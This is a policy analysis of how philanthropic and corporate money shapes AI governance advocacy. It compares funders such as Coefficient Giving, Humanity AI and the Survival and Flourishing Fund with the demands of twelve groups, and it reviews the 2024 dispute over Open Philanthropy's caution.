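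These are opinions, and people who choose to study social movements may be inclined to think that movements matter. Several respondents complained that the questions were too general to answer without knowing the country and the cause. Overall, respondents ranked the ability to mobilise and grow quickly in response to events as the most important organisational factor, which is difficult for a group that has to wait months for a grant.

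The experiments suggest that a foundation that wants modest reforms could leave radical groups to other donors and still benefit from them, as Friends of the Earth may have done. Funding both radicals and moderates might work less well, because moderates gain from the contrast, which could fade if the public learned that the same foundation funded both. None of the experiments tested this.

### Dislike of the demand or of the method?

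Funders in both fields had preferences, but only the foreign ministry is known to have objected to a ban itself. The climate foundations preferred a particular style of work, and their grant records don't show how they would have treated a professional insider group that wanted to end oil drilling. MacArthur pursued a drastic goal by conventional methods, then left when they did not achieve it on time. The Climate Emergency Fund wanted both disruption and urgency.

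Observers of AI funding could easily confuse a funder's preference for moderate demands with a preference for respectable methods, because the groups with the most severe demands are often the newest, the loudest and the least interested in research. The most informative cases are therefore groups that make severe demands but use respectable methods, such as a think tank of former officials that drafts a treaty to halt AI development.

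Neither field allows a fair comparison of the two approaches' results. The insiders' climate bill failed and arms control treaties collapsed, but insiders and arms controllers had most of the philanthropic money and often worked under hostile governments. The abolitionists won a treaty that binds none of the countries with nuclear weapons. Since the urgent campaigns had so much less money, we can't tell whether they achieved little because of unrealistic demands or a lack of funding.

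## Who pays for AI governance work, and what do the groups ask for?

We need to match each group's funders with what the group asks for to find out whether AI funders object to severe demands or only to disruptive methods. But many funders report a single total for AI safety that mixes laboratory research with policy work, and some don't announce political grants. None of the totals below covers AI governance alone.

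### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving made over $1 billion in grants across all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). More than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, so Good Ventures supplied about four-fifths. About a third of the total went to AI. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August alone. In March 2026, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had still thought AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

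The AI figures cover technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding", which mostly means training and recruiting people. Coefficient Giving gives no separate figure for policy. Berger's letter shows that funding for technical research more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. If both sets of figures use the same categories, funding for everything else, including any policy work, grew by about 60%, from $122 million to $194 million.

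The grants that Coefficient Giving has highlighted in 2026 also went to research. They include $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation working on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), more than $70 million over two years for the research lab Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The grants a funder highlights aren't a fair sample of all its grants, and Coefficient Giving has also hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Still, policy groups that read that a billion dollars is going to AI safety shouldn't assume that much of it is meant for them.

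Grantmaking has also become faster. Most grants now need active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates them, and a $10 million grant for a mathematics institute took 12 days from the first conversation. If grants to policy groups move as quickly, funding delays will hold those groups back less than they used to.

Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding may be shrinking even as its budget grows. A public tally of AI safety funders, compiled for grant seekers, lists about $550 million of giving in 2025, including about $400 million (72%) from Coefficient Giving. That $400 million is higher than Coefficient Giving's own figure, probably because the tally counts different programmes. The tally forecasts about $1.8 billion for 2026, including $1 billion (56%) from Coefficient Giving. These forecasts are rough; the one for Longview Philanthropy, which advises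 wealthy donors, assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. But if they are approximately right, a group that Coefficient Giving rejects has more alternatives than it did in 2025.

### Legacy foundations

Legacy foundations were paying for work on AI ethics well before ChatGPT. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that donors gave $26 million between 2017 and 2022 to the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center ran. Its funders were the Knight and Hewlett foundations, the Omidyar Group's Luminate, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. In 2023 a coalition that worked with the Biden administration pledged more than $200 million. In October 2025 ten foundations launched Humanity AI, which the MacArthur Foundation described as a five-year, $500 million initiative.

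We can't add these pledges together, because Ford, MacArthur and Packard belong to both coalitions and may count some grants toward both. Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes the first round of grants from the coalition's shared fund, in May 2026. The round gave $8 million to 12 organisations and set aside $10 million for later applicants. Together that is under 4% of the five-year pledge, though members may also count their separate grants toward it.

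Ten of the 12 organisations received $500,000 each. The AI Now Institute received a grant for policy research on how AI affects labour, climate and government, and the Center for Democracy and Technology received one to defend civil rights before legislators and regulators. Another grant funds guidance for colleges adopting AI. The largest award, $3 million, supports discussions in libraries about how AI should be used. Only a few grants, such as one to the Council on Foreign Relations, have purposes broad enough to include catastrophic risk.

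### Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes Tallinn's money using evaluators called recommenders, who each estimate how much good every additional dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn specifies how much to defer to each recommender. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn can adjust the result.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports $34.33 million in recommended funding for the 2025 round, well above the $10 million to $20 million the fund had predicted. A main panel of six recommenders worked in parallel with two panels of three, one on fairness and one on freedom. All three panels could consider every eligible application, so comparing their recommendations shows how much the choice of reviewer matters.

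The panels recommended a total of $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The freedom panel recommended $1,561,000 of this, the main panel $46,000 and the fairness panel nothing. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, had most of its support from the fairness panel, which recommended $318,000. The freedom panel recommended $7,000 for it and the main panel nothing.

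These differences fit the selection theory, but they probably overstate how much the panels disagreed. Two of the main panel's recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI and may have had to recuse themselves from its application. The fairness panel also had much less money to give, and a panel can spend its money on other groups if it expects another panel to fund this one.

MIRI's award was also partly conditional, because about $1,392,000 of it was a matching pledge that Tallinn pays only if other people donate. Matching is meant to make groups less dependent on a single donor, but a group with an unpopular demand then has to find other supporters before it gets most of the money.

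The Future of Life Institute has much less need to please outside donors. Politico reported in 2024 that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had given the institute tokens worth about $660 million in 2021. Token prices change quickly, so this is only a rough guide to what it can spend today. But spending 5% of that sum each year would come to $33 million, nearly as much as Tallinn's 2025 round.

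### Money from AI companies and their staff

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, started funding AI safety in 2026. Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. The foundation expected to spend over $1 billion in the following year across all its programmes, including medical research. The resilience programme's first four subjects are biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba wants there to be independent institutions that evaluate models. Such institutions would help anyone trying to write an audit law, but none of the four subjects is legislation.

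OpenAI itself is paying for some policy research. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that 14 projects would share $1 million, an average of about $71,000 each. The recipients include the conservative American Enterprise Institute, the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute and the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

Anthropic has spent much more on advocacy. It gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described Public First Action as a group that backs congressional candidates. Anthropic (2026) says its money can pay only for public education and policy work, not for influencing elections. The group promotes what Anthropic calls "sensible AI safeguards", which is an incremental position. Leading the Future, a political action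 committee that wants lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million in 2026, about three times Anthropic's total.

Anthropic's founders and staff could eventually give far more. All seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. When Fortune (2026) reported the pledge in January, each was worth an estimated $3.7 billion, so the pledge was worth about $21 billion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* put it at $112 billion after the company went public later that year at a $1.5 trillion valuation. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, worth about $75 billion at that valuation.

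Very little of this wealth can have reached policy groups so far. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the causes they are likely to fund range from global health to animal welfare. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones did.

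If owning shares makes donors cautious about severe policies, the grants of Anthropic's staff should become bolder as they sell.

### Which donors own shares in AI companies?

Several donors who fund AI safety have invested in the companies that AI policy would restrict. In 2021, Anthropic announced its first large investment round, led by Tallinn. The other investors included Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Swiss foundation now called Macroscopic Ventures. All four have supported AI safety work, though they may have since sold or donated some of their shares. The Omidyar Network bought a stake in Anthropic in 2024 with the stated aim of helping it keep its ethical commitments, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). The network belongs to Humanity AI, so the legacy foundations'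 coalition has such ties too. The OpenAI Foundation has the clearest conflict, because its wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's value.

Tallinn has a stake in an AI company but pays MIRI to campaign for a halt, so such a stake doesn't reliably make donors prefer mild policy. Schmidt's giving better fits the theory that it does, since he and his wife have committed hundreds of millions of dollars to accelerating science with AI. But he made his fortune in technology, so he would probably like the subject anyway. Two donors with shares in the same company can evidently want very different things from AI policy, so we can't infer a donor's preferences from the shares alone.

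### Twelve groups and their demands

The table lists each group's publicly known funders and any grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. The last column gives the group's strongest clear demand on record and the year the group made it. Some groups may have made stronger demands since.

| Group | Main known funders | Strongest stated demand |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | Coefficient Giving; Survival and Flourishing Fund ($1,022,000) | None as an institution; its researchers analyse policy options |
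| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Coefficient Giving | None as an institution; it supplies data and analysis |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Coefficient Giving | Binding safety rules, and no federal override of state AI laws (2025) |
| Encode | Survival and Flourishing Fund ($516,000) | California's SB 1047, with safety plans, audits and whistleblower protection (2024) |
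| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Survival and Flourishing Fund ($772,000) | SB 1047 (2024) |
| Secure AI Project | Survival and Flourishing Fund ($383,000) | California's SB 53, with published safety plans and incident reports (2025) |
| Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) | MacArthur, Ford, Rockefeller and others; Humanity AI ($500,000) | Compulsory disclosure of training data and model design (2023) |
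| AI Now Institute | Humanity AI ($500,000) | Enforceable law without further delay (2023) |
| MIRI | Individual donors; Survival and Flourishing Fund (up to $1,607,000) | An international agreement to halt development of superintelligence (2025) |
| ControlAI | Private donors | A worldwide ban on superintelligence (2026) |
| PauseAI | Mostly individual donors | A treaty that pauses training of the most powerful systems (2023) |
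| Future of Life Institute | Vitalik Buterin; earlier, Elon Musk | A ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support (2025) |

The four groups that want a halt or a ban get most of their money from individuals, including Tallinn and Buterin. None of them currently has Coefficient Giving or a legacy foundation as a main funder. We would expect this pattern if large professional funders preferred milder demands. But the table covers only 12 groups, chosen because they are well known, and doesn't show which groups applied to which funders.

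We also shouldn't count RAND and CSET as incremental just because they make no demands. Think tanks had that habit long before anyone paid them to study AI.

Tallinn's grants complicate the pattern most. He openly favours emergency measures such as off-switches and speed limits, yet his fund supports three groups in the table that campaigned for incremental state laws. MIRI's recommended grant was under 5% of the 2025 round. Neither ControlAI nor PauseAI is on the published list of recommendations, but the list omits some grants, and the groups may not have applied. Tallinn may think that reporting laws make stricter ones easier to pass, or he may leave more of the choice to his recommenders than his list of priorities suggests.

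In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Open Philanthropy had supplied most of the Center's funding, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported, so the largest funder was willing to support a group that used very alarming language. The following year, the Center's lobbying arm asked California for safety plans and audits. A group can use alarming language without making severe demands, so a funder that accepts the language may still dislike such demands.

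Americans for Responsible Innovation is a different kind of exception, because it has received large grants from Coefficient Giving for both its charitable work and its 501(c)(4) arm. Coefficient Giving therefore doesn't object to lobbying as such, though it may still object to severe demands.

### Present harms and future ones

Legacy foundations have little connection to emergency measures partly because they fund work on a different subject. A group that studies biased hiring software has no particular reason to demand a ban on superintelligence, whatever its funders think of such a ban. The severity of its demands on its own subject is more informative.

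Some of the work these foundations support has been confrontational, which suggests they don't fear conflict with industry. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that facial recognition systems made more mistakes on women and people with darker skin. Their research helped persuade Amazon, IBM and other companies to pull back from the technology in 2020. Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and other foundations have given a total of at least $5.6 million to the two researchers' organisations, the Algorithmic Justice League and DAIR. The Omidyar Network has supported antitrust lawsuits against Google and helped petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company.

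Still, the subjects a foundation chooses to fund affect the whole field. If it pays 12 groups to work on journalism, schools and labour, and none to work on loss of control over AI, the AI policy debate gains 12 groups that are unlikely to ask for a pause. This could happen even if the foundation had no view on how severe a policy should be. The same effect appears within Tallinn's fund, where the fairness panel recommended nothing for MIRI, Encode or the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, three groups whose demands range from state legislation to a global halt. The panel's interest in fairness explains this better than a dislike of severe policy, since it also turned down the groups with modest demands.

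### How much of the money pays for advocacy?

Former staff of the Center for AI Policy, which closed in 2025 for lack of funding, have published three widely used estimates. They estimate that AI governance has three full-time researchers for every advocate, that major funders employ four academic researchers for every advocacy expert, and that direct advocacy receives under 3% of AI safety funding. The Center was an advocacy group whose funders had turned it down, so its staff had a reason to see a bias against advocacy, but they also knew the field from working in it.

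The three-to-one ratio of researchers to advocates depends on who counts as a researcher. Suppose a field has 300 researchers and 100 advocates. If 50 of the researchers spend most of their time briefing officials and we count them as advocates, the ratio falls to 250 to 150, or about 1.7 to one. RAND and CSET employ many people who could be counted either way. The former employee who repeated the estimate thinks that five to one is more realistic for governance, and that including technical researchers would raise it to about 13 to one. He admits he knows little about how European think tanks divide their time.

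The estimate about grantmakers' backgrounds is also weak because there are very few grantmakers. Most funders in the tally of AI safety money have fewer than ten staff, and several have one or two. In a team of eight academics and two advocates, replacing two academics with advocates cuts the ratio of academics to advocates from 4:1 to 1.5:1. Coefficient Giving and Longview have both recruited people with policy experience since the estimate appeared, so the old ratio is probably out of date. The ratio also doesn't show how former academics vote on advocacy proposals.

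The figure of under 3% is partly a judgment. Its author searched published grants and found that less than 2% of the money went to direct advocacy. He raised the estimate because funders often keep political grants private and the search couldn't include individual donors. Someone familiar with the funding suggested a range of 1% to 10%, with 2.5% as the best guess. The author is 90% confident that the share is between 1% and 15%.

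The adviser guesses that AI safety receives about $800 million a year in total, which would put direct advocacy at anywhere from $8 million to $120 million, with a best guess of $20 million (2.5%). His total may be too high, since the funders in the public tally gave about $550 million in 2025. The definition of advocacy also makes a large difference, because he put the share at 5% to 15% when it included broader efforts to influence policy and opinion.

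### What newer figures change

In Tallinn's 2025 round, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project were together recommended for about $1.7 million, or 5% of the total. The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and presses for regulation, was recommended for another $1.6 million, bringing the share to nearly 10%. Not all of this money will pay for lobbying, but Tallinn seems to spend a larger share on advocacy than the field as a whole.

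Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action changes the amounts more, since it is twice the $20 million that the earlier estimate gave for a year of direct advocacy across the field. If other spending stayed the same, the 2026 total would be $60 million. But the field has also grown, and $60 million is about 3.3% of the $1.8 billion forecast for 2026 plus Anthropic's gift. Advocates may therefore have three times as much money, with almost no change in their share of the total.

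This calculation mixes a corporate gift with philanthropic grants, and some of the $40 million will pay for public education that the original estimate might have excluded. For a better estimate, Coefficient Giving would need to publish a separate total for its policy grants, split between research and lobbying.

The newer figures contain no evidence that emergency measures have gained much from the growth in advocacy. Public First Action promotes safeguards that its largest known donor, an AI company, calls sensible. The three lobbying groups in Tallinn's round are best known for supporting state laws on safety plans, audits and whistleblowers. If all these groups' budgets doubled next year, advocacy would have a larger share of the money, but Congress would hear more only about disclosure rules, not about a pause.

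## Did the largest funder discourage urgent advocacy?

Outsiders can't see the applications Coefficient Giving rejects, so the argument about whether it has discouraged urgent advocacy rests mostly on testimony. The fullest accounts date from 2024, when it was still called Open Philanthropy and several people who knew it well argued about it online. Many of them had a stake in the answer because they had lost its funding or worked there.

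### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said its work had stretched it too thin and it wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders believed in more and had time to follow. It took responsibility for the decision rather than leaving it with Open Philanthropy's staff, and said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

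The statement doesn't list the sub-causes. People in the later discussion named wild animal and invertebrate welfare. Open Philanthropy added that Good Ventures did not plan to fund research on whether digital minds deserve moral consideration, though Good Ventures later became open to this. A funder could drop all these subjects without changing its view of AI policy.

But the cuts also reached some groups that worked on AI safety, including Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. Its head, Oliver Habryka, called the new policy a blacklist. He said several Open Philanthropy employees had confirmed to him that a group working in an excluded area could lose support for all its other work. Dustin Moskovitz replied that he had tried a more precise approach first, but couldn't know every grantee and still felt responsible for what they did.

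Many participants assumed that Moskovitz was protecting his reputation. He thought this left out his sense of responsibility, and wrote that he no longer wanted to discover he had paid for a platform for "somebody I personally loathe". He also found it hard to spend energy on causes that didn't convince him, such as insect welfare. But he was willing to live with his anxiety about retribution for the couple's work in national politics, because he believed in that work.

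### Habryka's charge

Habryka had reasons to be angry with Open Philanthropy. It had stopped supporting Lightcone, and he had spent years building other channels for donors' money, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he says Open Philanthropy discouraged. He warned readers that he was partly speculating, though he was confident about the broad trends.

He claimed that to get a grant for work on long-term risks, applicants had to look unlikely to cause a public-relations problem, which meant not saying weird or controversial things or annoying anyone who might become the funder's ally. He argued that Open Philanthropy would never state this rule, because doing so would itself look bad, and that grantees who didn't infer it would receive less money or none. If he was right, grantees had a strong reason to censor themselves.

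His account comes closest to urgent policy when he discusses criticism of AI companies. He thought that by 2024 grantees could criticise OpenAI fairly freely, but that criticising Anthropic was slightly riskier. In his view, a grantee could mix praise of Anthropic with criticism, but would look bad for telling the company that it was harming the world and should stop. He didn't think the funder's concern for its reputation did the most damage here, though.

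Habryka's main evidence was a list of people and organisations he believed could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money. It included MIRI, which now campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, but also research institutes, a small-grants fund, and training programmes that ask nothing of lawmakers. The list fits a funder that avoids unconventional people at least as well as one that avoids groups making severe policy demands. Some entries were also guesses. Habryka doubted that Redwood Research could get a grant, though he was very uncertain, and it received a very large one in 2026. The funder may have changed in between.

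In a 2025 podcast, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka suggested that caution had grown because Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. Open Philanthropy's staff, he said, had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so a project had to be *obviously* safe for the funder's reputation. This would hurt unfamiliar groups more than groups that wanted strict policies. A famous think tank might get money to draft a treaty while a new group with a milder aim, such as audits, was still trying to explain its work to the funder.

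The podcast's hosts, Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, called the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to take part but sent a written response. In the comments on another posting of the episode, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a reader objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly rejected "reputation" as too simple a summary of his motives. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had disputed particular misreadings but confirmed the broad outline.

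Moskovitz conceded to Habryka that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", which he said he hadn't intended and would try to mitigate. But he was talking about people who worked at Open Philanthropy, and he didn't mention policy demands. He was also relying on Habryka's reading of those people's feelings, because he didn't work in the office, so his remark doesn't independently confirm Habryka's account.

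### Did it restrain people who spoke plainly?

Another commenter in the same discussion was more comfortable than Habryka with playing politics, and didn't much mind the funder's decision to drop parts of the rationalist community around LessWrong. But they said they had seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several efforts to explain the risks of AI to policymakers in plain terms. As they understood it, the funder thought the messengers were too inexperienced and might do harm.

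The commenter thought Open Philanthropy had judged this trade-off badly, but conceded that some people who understood the dangers of advanced AI knew little about policy, and that some gatekeeping might have prevented harm. The commenter also said the blocking had eased over time, perhaps because the funder had come to value direct advocacy more, or because the projects had found money elsewhere. The commenter named none of the blocked efforts, so readers can't check whether the advocates were too inexperienced.

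The commenter also said that Open Philanthropy had steered talented people towards testing AI models for dangerous abilities and towards "responsible scaling policies", in which companies set their own safety rules for increasingly capable systems. They blamed this on too much trust in the companies. If the account is accurate, the funder favoured research over advocacy and also helped make a mild form of governance the field's main project, at least for a time.

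The commenter's suspicion about the Center for AI Safety is less convincing. They doubted that the Center would have published its 2023 statement on the risk of extinction if its director had been deeply involved in Open Philanthropy's circle, where people had to defend their plans in long documents before acting. But the Center published it only a few months after receiving $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy.

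Another participant had heard people complain that Open Philanthropy made it harder to campaign publicly for AI safety policies because the funder feared the effect on Anthropic. The participant asked whether anyone had a specific example, and without one the complaint is hearsay.

### Muehlhauser's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, answered its critics in late 2024. He was better placed than any of them to know why it declined to fund a policy group, but he was also defending his own decisions. He sat on Anthropic's board in 2023, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), though an Open Philanthropy spokesperson said he had no financial interest in the company.

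Muehlhauser began by saying that Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of the opportunities it came across, and that people couldn't tell the reason from the refusal alone. Staff might like a project but think another funder suited it better, or they might have other priorities that quarter. He said most of the guesses he had heard about particular refusals were wrong, and that a grant didn't mean Open Philanthropy agreed with everything its recipient did.

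He also denied that grantees had to agree with Open Philanthropy. It had supported hundreds of people who disagreed with its basic premises, including some who doubted that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Grantees often disagreed with each other and sometimes campaigned for nearly opposite policies. Open Philanthropy's own AI teams spent almost no time pressing for particular policies.

He said bluntly that he thought frontier AI companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions. He said several grantees regularly criticised the companies in official statements, and he wished this happened more often. Some also proposed rules that nearly every frontier company seemed to oppose. A colleague later collected examples of staff and grantees criticising the companies. These show that criticism was possible, but not how common it was, because the colleague used whatever examples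 were readily available.

Muehlhauser thought some work was better suited to other donors. European policy groups, for example, might do better with European money, and some organisations wanted funders without Open Philanthropy's connections to AI companies. Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other philanthropists. In the past year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

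Finally, he explained why so little of the money went to advocacy for specific measures. Open Philanthropy was unsure how large the danger from AI was, which risks were worst, when they might arrive, and what would reduce them, so it had put most of its money in this field into developing talent and basic knowledge.

Muehlhauser thus accepts that the funder preferred research and training to advocacy, but gives a reason other than fear of embarrassment. His reason counts against a campaign for audits as well as one for a pause. But it depends on timing, because basic knowledge helps only if there is time to use it. A funder that expected a catastrophe within three years would have less reason to wait for better evidence.

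### Conservative groups and the limits of Good Ventures

Muehlhauser also accepted part of the charge about right-of-centre groups. In his first post he said Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such groups to "several funders". When a reader pointed out that he hadn't said whether Good Ventures was one of them, Muehlhauser confirmed that it did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. He rejected Habryka's claim that Good Ventures refused anything even slightly right of centre, and said the boundaries were fuzzy and might move.

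Both sides agree that Good Ventures had such a limit, which makes it the best-established point in the dispute. The reader argued that a funder this important should say openly what it won't support, because people choose careers and start organisations based on what they think will get funded.

Muehlhauser didn't think the limit should deter anyone. He said other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, for good right-of-centre projects, but years of searching had turned up only a few. Habryka doubted this and thought Open Philanthropy's earlier choices had cut it off from people who could do the work. The two accounts are compatible, because if founders expect a refusal, they won't apply, and the funder will see few good applications.

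Habryka and Muehlhauser also argued about how much the other donors mattered. Habryka estimated that around 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly of his own team. Habryka admitted that the share in AI governance might be substantially lower, but he also wanted to leave out of the count any gifts that the other donors would have made anyway.

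### The opposite charge

In 2023, before most of this dispute, Politico reported nearly the opposite complaint, that Open Philanthropy was making Washington too worried about catastrophe. The article focused on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows.

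By late 2023, three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing regime for advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had also given RAND more than $15 million that year for research on AI and biosecurity, and had committed $97 million to CSET since 2019.

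Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that this network would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called talk of an AI catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He argued that Congress might act on AI only once before it lost interest, so a law about distant dangers could take the place of one about present harms. Like the funder, both critics wanted lawmakers to address the problems they themselves worked on.

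Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the fellowships served no particular policy goals and that Horizon did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks or send them to particular offices. But Open Philanthropy had written in a 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks. The funder also wrote that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

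Although the salaries are documented, the fellows' influence on legislation is mostly inferred. Several of the offices said senators or senior staff controlled the fellows' work. Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

The article has firmer evidence about RAND. In April 2023, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott told members of the Omidyar Network that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the proposal wasn't yet final and that Open Philanthropy's money didn't affect its recommendations. Alstott may well have wanted licensing anyway, in which case the grants gave a platform to someone who already shared the funder's concerns.

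Critics also suspected a financial motive, because licensing might protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller rivals. Levine replied that such rules would burden the big companies more. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported a cruder accusation that the writer Kevin Bass made in September 2026, that Anthropic was using fears of "AI doom" to raise the value of Moskovitz's shares. Protos had not checked the accusation. Moskovitz said all the shares belonged to his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Owning such shares could equally make a donor wary of halting AI development.

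### Can both charges be true?

The two charges mostly concern different things. Raji and Venkatasubramanian objected to the subject the money promoted, while Habryka objected to the limits on how grantees could behave. A funder can pay dozens of people to talk about catastrophe and still prefer those who do so quietly, have good credentials and don't demand a halt. Alstott fits this description, since he took his proposal to congressional staff and asked others not to publish it.

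Habryka explained Horizon's success similarly. He thought Open Philanthropy liked the organisation partly because it looked professional, made no public statements, and would probably go along with the funder's wishes about messaging.

The charges also concern different periods. Politico described grants made up to 2023, while Habryka said the worst of the caution began between mid-2023 and early 2024. Hostile press coverage may have contributed to that caution. But one participant in the 2024 discussion pointed out that most of the bad publicity had been about work that Good Ventures continued to fund, especially work on extinction risk from AI. This makes it hard to explain the cuts only as an attempt to avoid criticism.

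The accounts do conflict over whether Open Philanthropy discouraged blunt warnings. If its network was frightening Congress, as Venkatasubramanian believed, the funder can't have been suppressing every stark warning. Alstott testified to a Senate panel about existential risks, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from him and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The anonymous commenter's story could still be true, because the commenter described the funder objecting to inexperienced messengers. On this evidence, Open Philanthropy cared more about who delivered a warning than about how frightening it was.

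The funded experts weren't calling for a pause, but Open Philanthropy's money supported more than the mildest reforms, since licensing falls in the middle of the five proposals ranked earlier. Neither Habryka nor Politico described the most informative kind of case, an experienced group that asked for money to campaign for a halt and learned why it was refused.

### Advocacy, treaties and pauses since 2025

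The clearest change since the dispute concerns advocacy. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving wrote that progress in AI had increased the political appetite for advocacy and communications, and that many promising new initiatives had followed. It then sought a grantmaker to fund strategic communications on AI governance, and expected many strong candidates to come from "communications, advocacy, or campaigns". A later job notice, reposted on the careers site Jobera, is for a political strategist with experience running or funding campaigns on particular issues.

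Its grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation show that it doesn't object to lobbying as such. Forbes India's *Change agents* says that Tuna and Moskovitz are increasing their grants for AI safety, and that they often try to shape the work of AI companies through research, policy advocacy "and even lobbying".

Good Ventures' preferences still lead it to decline some good projects. Coefficient Giving estimated in 2025 that it could usually offer other donors AI safety grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the next ones Good Ventures would make. The difference comes partly from the projects Good Ventures declines and partly from the extra value of a new donor, since many of the best grantees want to get only a minority of their money from any one source.

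In July 2026 Coefficient Giving put Caleb Watney in charge of its work on US AI policy. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster scientific and industrial progress, and he also oversees Coefficient Giving's fund for economic growth. In *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he says philanthropy's role is to put "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and thoughtful people in the room to debate them. *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, also from Coefficient Giving, says the new team will build institutions and lasting coalitions across party lines, and that its grantmakers are expected to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. This sounds more like preparation for many possible laws than a campaign for one. A coalition that includes both parties may also need milder demands to stay together, though that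 is a guess.

The funder has shown interest in international cooperation without endorsing a treaty banning AI development. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, with a January 2026 deadline, invited work on international coordination, policy and law. Muehlhauser still leads a team for AI governance and international policy. Jobera's notice also advertises a role for a China specialist to support cooperation on AI safety between China and the West, including through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. A treaty to halt AI development would need such contacts, but so would a much weaker agreement to share information about accidents.

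Tuna has come closest to saying how strict AI policy should be. She told Forbes India that managing the risks requires coordination across companies and countries, and compared AI to nuclear energy. She said early accidents had led the United States to regulate nuclear power almost "out of existence", and that more thoughtful rules beforehand might have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. She was arguing for acting early, but she also treated very strict regulation as a failure to avoid. She wasn't discussing superintelligence in that comparison and may think differently about it.

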